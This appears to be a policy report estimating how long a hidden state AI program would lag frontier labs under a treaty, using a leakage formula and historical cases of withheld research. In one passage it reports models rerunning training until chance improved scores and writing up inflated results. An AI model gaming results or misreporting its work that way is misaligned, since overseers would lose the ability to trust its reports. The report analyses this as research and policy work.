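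AI helps a program's staff get more done. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the task had a clear score, and someone had already decided it was worth doing.

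*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's share rises to 35% if one ignores that its method slowed training.

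Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. This would be a particular problem for a secret program, which would have few people to check the write-ups. The warehouse could make about 80 attempts a day, so even if only one in a thousand succeeded, it would have a real discovery about every two weeks. But someone would have to find it among a thousand write-ups, most of them claiming success.

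Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which was evidently in its training data. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the published result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. A hidden program that relies on AI to turn other people's papers into working methods would face the same difficulty.

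Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer each. The agents had $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus computing time for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors graded the agents' papers like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

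The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human researchers, then dismissed them after testing on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which could have biased them but probably doesn't explain scores this low. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and completed five papers, which AI reviewers also rated low on novelty.

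These were all closed models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes open-weight models, which a hidden program could download. Each model was given eight Nvidia H200 chips, no internet access and a recipe for training a small language model, and had to match the recipe's quality in fewer training steps. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs.

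| Model | Weights | Share of gap closed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Secret | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Secret | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Secret | 36% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Public | 20% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Public | 12% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 led partly because it ran longer, but it was also ahead after 24 hours, when it had closed 41% of the gap and Kimi K3 had closed 24%. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas. The better ones tested them more carefully, for example by repeating borderline results and returning to rejected ideas after the recipe changed. None found a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect doubts that improvements from such a small contest would carry over to real training runs.

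A hidden program can already download an AI that improves a known recipe about as well as most closed models do, and the warehouse has room for hundreds of experiments on such improvements at once. AI is still bad at deciding which questions matter and noticing when an approach has failed. A few experienced scientists could supply that judgment, so a small human team with many AIs doing the engineering is a more realistic threat than a program with no human researchers.

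These weaknesses may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that the improvement is becoming harder to measure. The Decoder reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Incremental work is worth less to a hidden program than a major change of approach, which could save it years.

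Because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, a hidden program would get an AI researcher of a given quality some months after the leading companies, and on the same day as every open developer. This would ease its shortage of people but not its shortage of chips, so open developers could run more copies of the same AI and test more of its ideas.

A program could escape this position if its AI improved itself fast enough. Epoch AI explains that this depends on how much software progress researchers get from more effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, every generation of AI speeds up the next. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Methods that help only in large training runs would also slow the process for anyone who can't add chips, and a hidden program would reach that limit before open developers did. Limited compute and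 the need for data from real-world experiments could hold back even much better agents, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the Kirgis study.

### Ahead of the open frontier but behind the closed one

Companies already pass the best open models in particular skills. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a programming model that Cognition made by post-training Kimi K3 with its own methods. On three of four programming tests, SWE-2 beat the best closed model or came within four points of it. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 4, Cognition's training raised Kimi K3's score from 21.5% to 27.3%, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%. A hidden program with good engineers could probably do something similar for the skill it cared about most, but would probably remain far behind the best closed models on the hardest tasks.

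The closed frontier is also further ahead than public scores suggest. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics contest in 2025, when the company was still months from releasing it.

A hidden program can pass the closed frontier only if its lead over the open frontier is longer than the gap between the two frontiers. If that gap is six months and others take two years to rediscover the program's findings, the program has to improve its software more than a quarter as fast as all open researchers together. A program that works a tenth as fast would stay about ten weeks ahead of the open frontier, which is still almost four months behind the closed one. Leaked methods would bring it closer to the leading companies but could not take it past them.

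Passing the open frontier could still be valuable to a state whose rivals rely on released models. A state that wanted an advantage over the United States or China would have to pass the closed frontier, which is much harder while the leading companies keep advancing. A treaty that stopped them would make it easier, but a program with a tenth of their chips that relied on its own discoveries, at a tenth of the threefold yearly pace, would still need about 21 years to make up the difference.

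## Estimating the lag under different amounts of openness

The 21-year estimate for a program that relies on its own discoveries comes from dividing the gap by the speed at which the program's software improves. The same division works for a program that also learns from other people's research. The formula below is this report's own arithmetic and is much cruder than the models forecasters use.

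Suppose that when an agreement starts, the leaders have R times as much computing power as the hidden program, whose stock of chips never changes. Open software becomes g times as efficient each year, and a fraction f of that progress (the leak fraction) reaches the program. The program can train what the leaders could train at the start once its own software has become R times as efficient, which takes T years:

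T = log R ÷ (f × log g)

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents compete with 100 million working on AI research, so R is 200. A 200-fold gap is 7.64 doublings. If software efficiency triples each year, it doubles 1.58 times a year, and if 67% of that improvement leaks, the program gets 1.06 doublings a year. Dividing 7.64 by 1.06 gives a lag of 7.2 years. By then the leaders' software would be about 2,700 times as efficient as at the start, and the program's 200 times.

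The table repeats the calculation for the project's three leak fractions and for three estimates of software progress: the threefold rate that MIRI uses, Ho's tenfold guess and Scher's twentyfold forecast.

| Yearly software improvement | Total research transparency (67% leaks) | Filtered transparency (47%) | Algorithmic security (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.2 years | 10.3 years | 34 years |
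| 10-fold | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 16 years |
| 20-fold | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |

Even if every improvement leaked at once, the shortage of chips would still cause a lag of 4.8 years at the slowest rate and 1.8 years at the fastest. Filtering what researchers publish adds about three years at the slowest rate and a little over one at the fastest. Confining the researchers adds between 10 and 27 years.

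### What the formula leaves out

The program starts with everything already public, because f applies only to later research. But it lacks the methods that companies have kept to themselves. If those put the leaders' software six months ahead, the program needs about nine more months to make up that difference when 67% of later research leaks. If every new method reached the program two years after its discovery, the lag would grow by two years, whatever the other inputs.

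A treaty may also slow progress. If regulators halved the pace, which one commenter thought was the most they could do, every lag in the table would double. A program that could read everything the leaders published would then need 14.4 years instead of 7.2. That is longer than the 10.3 years it would need if governments filtered publications but let progress continue at full speed.

The program's own research shortens the lag, most of all when little leaks. Suppose its staff make discoveries at a tenth of the leaders' pace, and none of those discoveries overlap with what leaks. At threefold progress, the lag under total transparency falls only from 7.2 years to 6.3, but under algorithmic security it falls from 34 years to 20. A program with one two-hundredth of the chips might struggle to work even that fast. Still, the 34-year figure is probably too high, because a state that hid half a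 million chips would use some of them for research.

Scale-dependent methods would raise the estimate. By Forethought's figures, a developer who never added compute got only about half as many doublings from new methods as those who did. If a hidden program lost half its gains in this way, the 7.2 years would again become 14.4. The real loss is probably smaller, because a program with 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, three times the estimate for Grok 4, and most known methods help at that scale.

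Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them failed every five years, the 7.2-year lag would grow to nearly nine years. Under algorithmic security and threefold progress, the program would lose chips almost as fast as its software improved, and would effectively never catch up.

The formula also assumes steady progress. A new design that needed far fewer chips could close the whole gap at once for whoever had it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's team replies that such leaps have been rare. They take the long, unsuccessful search for brain-like designs as evidence that such designs are hard to build. That is a fair argument about the past, but it is weak evidence about a decade in which AI systems may do much of the searching.

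### Comparison with the AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden program to need "somewhere north of a decade", in the words of Astral Codex Ten. In the project's scenario, the program would reach superintelligence around 2044, fourteen years after the pause. With the same number of chips, the slowest rate of progress and the project's preferred level of openness, the formula gives 7.2 years.

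Much of the difference arises because the formula stops when the program can match the leaders of 2030, but in the scenario those leaders were still about a year away from superintelligence. If their training compute had grown fivefold and their software had improved threefold in that year, as in the recent past, their effective compute would have grown 15-fold. The hidden program would have to make up that growth as well as the 200-fold gap in chips, or 3,000-fold in all, which takes 10.9 years. If software progress were only about a fifth slower, it would take fourteen years.

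Plan A is supposed to slow software progress by more than a fifth. If it halved the pace, the formula would give almost 22 years, so the project's model presumably includes a good deal of research by the hidden program itself. The model includes little help from the open world's AI systems. By the mid-2030s of the scenario, companies sell access to AI as capable as top human experts, but the team thinks a secret project would find it very hard to use these systems for AI research without the monitors noticing.

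The estimate of more than a decade depends on governments keeping software progress slow. If software improved tenfold a year, the leaders' missing year would have brought a 50-fold gain, and the program would need six years to make up the total. At twentyfold a year, it would need about five. A program that started in 2030 would then finish around 2035 or 2036, well before 2040, when the project expects inspectors to be sure that nobody is hiding anything.

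The team's reply also gives a smaller ratio of computing power, with a secret project having roughly 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if the state had prepared its chip diversion well. At that ratio, with threefold progress and 67% leakage, the program would match the leaders of 2030 in 4.6 years and reach superintelligence in 8.3. The reply doesn't explain the 30-fold figure, but it would be about right for a program with 3 million chips, the 1.5% of the world total that governments couldn't trace.

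### Checking the formula against China's laboratories

Chinese AI companies have far fewer chips than American ones but read the same papers, so they are the nearest thing to a test of the formula. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. If R is 20 and all software progress reaches Chinese companies, the formula gives a lag of 2.7 years when software improves threefold a year, 1.3 years when it improves tenfold and 1.0 year when it improves twentyfold. Liang's two years would fit an improvement of about 4.5-fold a year.

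His figures are shaky, though. They come from a document that circulated on the Chinese internet as a transcript of the four-hour meeting. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates parts of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the document. The Chinese news outlet Yicai saw minutes of a meeting at which Liang called computing resources the biggest gap with the United States, according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The delay is also uncertain, since Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports it as six to 18 months. That range would fit the two faster rates.

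Spending gives a rough check on the 5%. According to Cheung and Wang, AI spending in 2025 came to at least $350 billion at America's four biggest technology companies and less than $40 billion at their Chinese equivalents, a ratio of about nine. But Chinese companies get less for their money, as Huawei's systems may cost 50% to 200% more than Nvidia's, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. A 20-fold gap in computing power is therefore plausible, although the true gap may be closer to tenfold.

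### Why the measured lags are shorter

Outsiders have measured much shorter lags than the formula gives. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first five months of 2026, and CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. For the formula to give a four-month lag with a twentieth of the chips, software would have to improve 8,000-fold a year, which is implausible.

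Most of the difference arises because the formula and the measurements answer different questions. The formula gives the time that a program with a fixed stock of chips needs to match a fixed target. A measured lag is the age of the American model that a Chinese one matches, and American companies had fewer chips when they trained their older models. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, a company with a twentieth of today's amount has a quarter of what the leaders used a year ago. The lag behind a moving leader is therefore:

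lag = log R ÷ (log of yearly growth in compute + log g)

With R at 20 and fivefold annual growth in compute, this gives a lag of 13 months at threefold software progress, nine at tenfold and eight at twentyfold. These lags are close to the longer measurements. But a hidden program trying to reach the level at which a treaty froze the leaders would get no such help from growth in compute, because its target was trained on the leaders' full stock of chips. China's short lag therefore understates how hard it would be for a hidden program to catch up.

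The national ratio is also too large for comparing one laboratory with another, since several companies share America's chips. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a more direct comparison:

| American model | Chinese model | Ratio of training compute | Time between releases | Scores on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), May 2025 | 8 | 3 months | 142.0 and 142.2 |
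| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 11 | 6 months | 150.0 and 148.2 |

With R at 10, the lag behind a moving leader falls to between six and ten months, depending on the rate of software progress. The three-month gap in the first row is still shorter. One likely reason is that the American model was not the most efficient of its time, so DeepSeek had less to make up than the difference in compute suggests. The figure for GPT-5 is also speculative.

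Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months. That is only twice as many chips as the hidden warehouse has, and V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April, was presumably trained on fewer. A company of roughly the warehouse's size can therefore stay within a year of the leaders if it works in the open, at least on the tests people use. DeepSeek may not be able to keep this up. Digital Citizen also reports that Liang estimated a model on the scale of today's largest would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, far more than DeepSeek has.

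Distillation probably shortens the real lag as well, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's compute. Anthropic guesses that America's lead would be 12 to 24 months without distillation and smuggled chips, which is about what the formula gives for China at the two faster rates.

Public tests also make Chinese models look closer than they are, since open models lag about twice as far on private tests as on public ones. Cheung and Wang report that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed at all. His company would gain from claiming the opposite, so his view deserves some weight.

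China also gives a rough estimate of the covert penalty, which is the extra time a hidden program would need compared with the same state working openly. At threefold progress a year, an open Chinese effort with a twentieth of America's chips would need 2.7 years to match a fixed target, and a hidden one with 500,000 chips would need 7.2, a penalty of about four and a half years. The penalty falls to about two years at tenfold progress and just over a year and a half at twentyfold.

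### Which input matters most

The table below starts from the case of total transparency and threefold progress, then changes one input at a time.

| Change | Lag in years |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| 1.5 million hidden chips instead of 500,000 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 hidden chips | 9.4 |
| 47% of progress leaks | 10.3 |
| 14% leaks | 34 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 3.4 |
| Software improves 1.7-fold a year (half the pace) | 14.4 |
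| Software improves 1.3-fold a year | 30 |

The number of hidden chips matters least, because the formula uses its logarithm. Halving the hidden stock adds only about 11 months to the lag. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total and more than the scenario's entire hidden program. Losing that third would raise R from 20 to 30 and delay Chinese companies by only two to four months, depending on how fast software improves. Governments still have to trace most chips, since a program with as many as the leaders would have no lag. But once they have traced nearly all of them, finding a few more adds little to the lag.

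The formula multiplies the leak fraction by the logarithm of the pace of software progress, so the two have equal effects. Governments can cut the leak fraction substantially only by confining researchers for years, and even then it might not fall to 14%. Filtering alone lengthens the lag by less than half.

The pace of software progress is the most uncertain input and has the largest effect. Even if researchers publish almost everything, the lag ranges from 30 years if progress is 1.3-fold a year to less than three years if it is twentyfold. The faster figures come from companies that were competing freely and adding chips, so they are probably too high for progress under a treaty. According to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A hidden program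 would have fewer chips for research than China's open companies do, so a slowdown among the leaders should hold it back even more.

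## What happened when research was withheld in the past

In the formula, governments can choose the share of progress that leaks. Scientists and officials have tried several times to keep research out of print, and their attempts give some idea of how far that share can fall and what everyone else loses when it does.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a uranium atom could split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that governments would use it to build enormously powerful bombs. He had already proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists received that proposal coolly, the historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret*. They found secrecy alien to science, and some suspected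 that Szilard wanted to make money from his patents.

Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about withholding their research. Fermi at first rejected the idea because he thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. After a long argument in March 1939, he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. On 31 March, Szilard's friends cabled a plan to the French group led by Frédéric Joliot. Physicists would still send papers to journals to prove when they made each discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

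Two prominent British physicists promptly promised to support the plan, and the editor of *Physical Review* joined. Joliot refused. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a single letter that had already been published. Weart found that Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle and feared losing credit, and with it funding, to anyone who broke the agreement. He doubted that private copies of papers would stay out of Germany, and the plan seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. In April 1939 his group published evidence that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both governments then began supporting research.

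The second attempt worked better. By early 1940 Europe was at war, but American physicists were still publishing. Szilard held back a paper of his own. He also asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that a common material would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but his university's senior physicist persuaded him to keep the measurement secret. Louis Turner, at Princeton, delayed a paper that, unknown to him, described the easiest route to a bomb. Then in June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related result because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

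Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used the uproar to set up a review system. He asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which circulated them by mail and decided which to hold back. The journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, with no help from the government. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

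German scientists later measured the same material as Fermi and wrongly concluded that it wouldn't work. They turned to a much rarer one and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's number could conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the strongest example of withholding a result from a rival, but it depended on the Germans' mistake. If they had measured correctly, they would have lost only the time the experiment took.

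### What the silence revealed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He may have had another clue in a paper he co-wrote for *Physical Review* in 1940. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books points out that the paper should have interested hundreds of physicists but then dropped out of public view.

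Even readers without Flerov's expertise could see that American scientists were withholding research. Time magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced voluntary censorship of scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, so readers could tell which subject was affected.

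Flerov's letter was probably not decisive, since Soviet intelligence also confirmed the Western project. The wartime Soviet effort involved only about twenty physicists, according to the Nuclear Museum, and sped up in 1945 after the first American test. The halt in publication revealed that a project existed, but it still kept the contents of the withheld papers from the Soviets.

An open agreement to withhold AI research would give away less than withholding it secretly, because everyone would know why the papers had stopped. But if censors blocked only papers on one kind of network design, the gap could still show a hidden program where to look. A ban on broad categories, such as the one MIRI proposes, would reveal less but stop far more harmless work.

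Researchers who stop publishing can also expose a secret program. Two RAND researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, worked out that the Soviets had begun atomic research at about the same time as the Americans. Time reported that most of their evidence came from little-used Russian scientific journals in the Library of Congress. A state that moved its best AI researchers to a secret site would have to explain why they no longer published. Inspectors could notice this only while other researchers kept publishing, because otherwise the program's staff would not stand out.

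### Publishing the outline but not the details

The US Army released Smyth's history in August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, let Smyth describe in broad terms which methods of making bomb fuel had worked. He thought newspapers would soon reveal that much anyway, and he kept the details secret. Critics said the choice of method was the more important secret, because anyone who started with the right one would work out the details for themselves. A Soviet planner with the book could at least avoid spending years on a method that had failed.

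The Soviets quickly translated the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, and printed it widely enough for the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to read a copy in a labor camp. The army's first printing, of about 1,000 copies, had mentioned an unforeseen problem that nearly stopped some American reactors. Someone deleted that sentence from the commercial edition, which appeared a month later. The Russian translators said they had used the commercial edition, but their version included the deleted sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, who compared the versions in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had screened the book closely. The deletion may have drawn attention to the sentence, and an AI company that posted a paper and then removed a paragraph would run the same risk.

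By the 1960s so much about nuclear weapons had been published that the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to know what a country could do with it. From 1964 to 1967 it ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might build the bomb next. Three physicists with new doctorates had to design a credible weapon from public sources alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that an expert's raised eyebrow wouldn't give anything away.

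They produced a design after about three person-years of work. They were much less experienced than the scientists of the 1940s, but they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics. A hidden AI program has the same advantages when it copies a capability someone else has already demonstrated.

Livermore staff called the Nth Country Experiment a success, and one of them told the physicists that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang." The historian Wellerstein is skeptical in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012). Censors removed most of the evaluation from the public version, but what remains indicates that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' predictions, and one evaluator thought their confidence was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that outsiders can't tell whether the design would have worked, and he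 doubts that three newcomers had all the skills they needed. The three were also not typical physicists, since Livermore put them in the top quarter of American physics graduates.

The experiment also left out the expensive part, making the bomb material. A plant to do this would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff, and would have been much harder to hide than a few physicists in a library. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a downloadable model, which comes with much of the expensive work already done.

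The US government still withholds the list of public sources the physicists used, evidently because it thinks that knowing which papers matter can be nearly as sensitive as a secret. Tutorials and surveys that identify which AI methods are useful may therefore help a hidden program more than many of the original papers, and they are harder to restrict because they contain nothing new.

American law treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 a court used that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. A newspaper then published similar information, and the court lifted the order, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

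### Secrecy orders on patents

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret. The office then stopped examining the application, and anyone who disclosed the invention faced up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts about 11,200 such orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. Officials issued orders for more than half the applications in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. They lifted almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

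Gross measured how much later invention built on each patent by counting the later patents that cited it. He couldn't just compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, and those would have attracted more citations anyway. He compared each secret patent with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then looked at how the difference changed between early and late filings. Nearly all the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

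Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Gross thinks the longer secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, because the difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. He found no such effect for companies with government contracts, which could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

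Patents for secret inventions filed in 1940 and 1941 also took about twice as long as usual to be granted, a delay of about two and a half years. Gross searched the chemical company Du Pont's catalogs for new terms from patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. This difference had disappeared by 1949. Companies that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the affected fields, and many had not returned by 1960. Small firms and those without a government customer were the most likely to leave.

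Wartime patent secrecy probably kept inventions out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles through later patents and scanned books. Words from secret patents spread no faster than others until 1945, when their use jumped. This is good evidence about what the public knew, but it can't show what foreign spies learned.

People who want AI to slow down might welcome some of these losses, because fewer inventions mean slower open progress, and in the formula that delays a hidden program as much as a smaller leak does. But the method would be hard to repeat. The Patent Office could seize inventions because inventors submitted them to get patents, but most AI researchers don't need anyone's permission to publish a method.

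### Scientists cut off from foreign journals

Censorship is one way to keep research from a rival, and war has sometimes done it without any plan. After 1914 scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners largely lost contact. Allied scientists then boycotted the other side until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps in Harvard's library to see how late foreign journals arrived:

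| Journal | Country | Delay before the war | Delay during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* | Germany | 26 days | about 500 days |
| *Comptes Rendus* | France | 21 days | 45 days |
| *Nature* | Britain | 10 days | 27 days |

A study of papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 found that, after World War I began, the share of citations going to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work rather than that they refused to cite it for political reasons.

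Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists in fields that had relied on the other side's best work with scientists in fields that had relied on their own side's. American biochemists, who had depended on enemy research, published about 30% fewer papers a year than expected from the output of American biologists. The most productive scientists lost the most, and losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

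A hidden program cut off from new papers might suffer more than a 30% loss, because the biochemists could still talk to everyone on their own side. It would also be harder to cut off, since one downloaded copy of an AI paper is enough for a whole program, while a German journal had to cross an ocean in wartime. The finding about the top 1% is more useful for policy. If a few papers provide most of the value, withholding only those might achieve much of the benefit of withholding everything, provided someone can identify them in time.

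However, both sides lost access, and open laboratories would suffer a similar loss if governments stopped all AI researchers from publishing. People who want research to stop would accept that, but those who want safety research to continue would not.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades, but outsiders discovered it anyway. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, then tried to control further work. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organizers of a conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export law, but the speakers went ahead. The government also placed secrecy orders on two inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests.

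Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, sought a law to restrict cryptography research, but Congress had no interest in it. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes the voluntary system that followed as a last-ditch compromise. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's lawyer, began working it out in 1980. Authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Authors did not have to take part or do what the agency asked. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that the system would become compulsory.

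By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains why voluntary review suited cryptography. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the papers. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and that the risk would grow as more people joined the field.

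The National Research Council described the system as still in effect in 1996, with few requests for changes and no lasting harm to research. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it eventually "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both accounts can be true, because the system was voluntary and nobody formally abolished it.

The NSA's review of cryptography papers before publication may not have withheld much that mattered, because the most important ideas were public before it began. MIT had already received 7,000 requests for a report on RSA, the encryption method its researchers invented in 1977. The NSA could have objected even earlier, when it reviewed the grant application that funded some of that work, but the wording was so general that its staff missed the significance. Publication did less damage than the agency had feared because few people outside governments used strong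 encryption. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, later said that he would now ask how quickly such methods could protect companies' information.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving the details out of the published papers. It could not enforce this, but the scientists and the journals, *Nature* and *Science*, held off publishing. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals agreed to cut the papers only if the US government set up a system for handling the missing details.

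The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, after the scientists revised their papers and presented more data. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's (CIDRAP, *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*). Its members had seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot a dangerous strain (WGBH, *Scientific Journals Plan to Publish Contentious Bird Flu Research*, 2012). The Dutch government still used export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper (CIDRAP, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). It must have relented, because both papers had appeared in full by late June (for the second, see Associated Press, 2012).

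The scientists did more to hold back the research itself. They paused experiments on such viruses for about a year, until 40 of them signed a letter in January 2013 supporting a restart in countries that had dealt with the safety problems (CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). The US government also began requiring its agencies to review risky research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins. Both measures applied before there were results to publish, when scientists had less to lose by cooperating and fewer of their colleagues knew the results.

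### Which conditions hold for AI

Breit's committee succeeded with so few people because nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. Cryptography was nearly as small a field in 1980. AI has far more researchers, and many post papers online without needing an editor's approval. Only a handful of companies can test a method in the largest training runs, though, and they already keep much of what they learn secret. An agreement among them to withhold research is at least as plausible as it was among the fission laboratories, but it would cover only part of the research a hidden program can use.

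Costly equipment protected nuclear secrets because few laboratories could make the discoveries and few countries could use them. In AI, a small university group can often develop a new method with a few chips, although mostly only large programs can exploit it. Withholding AI research therefore depends on many people cooperating, while a shortage of chips limits a hidden program whether or not they do.

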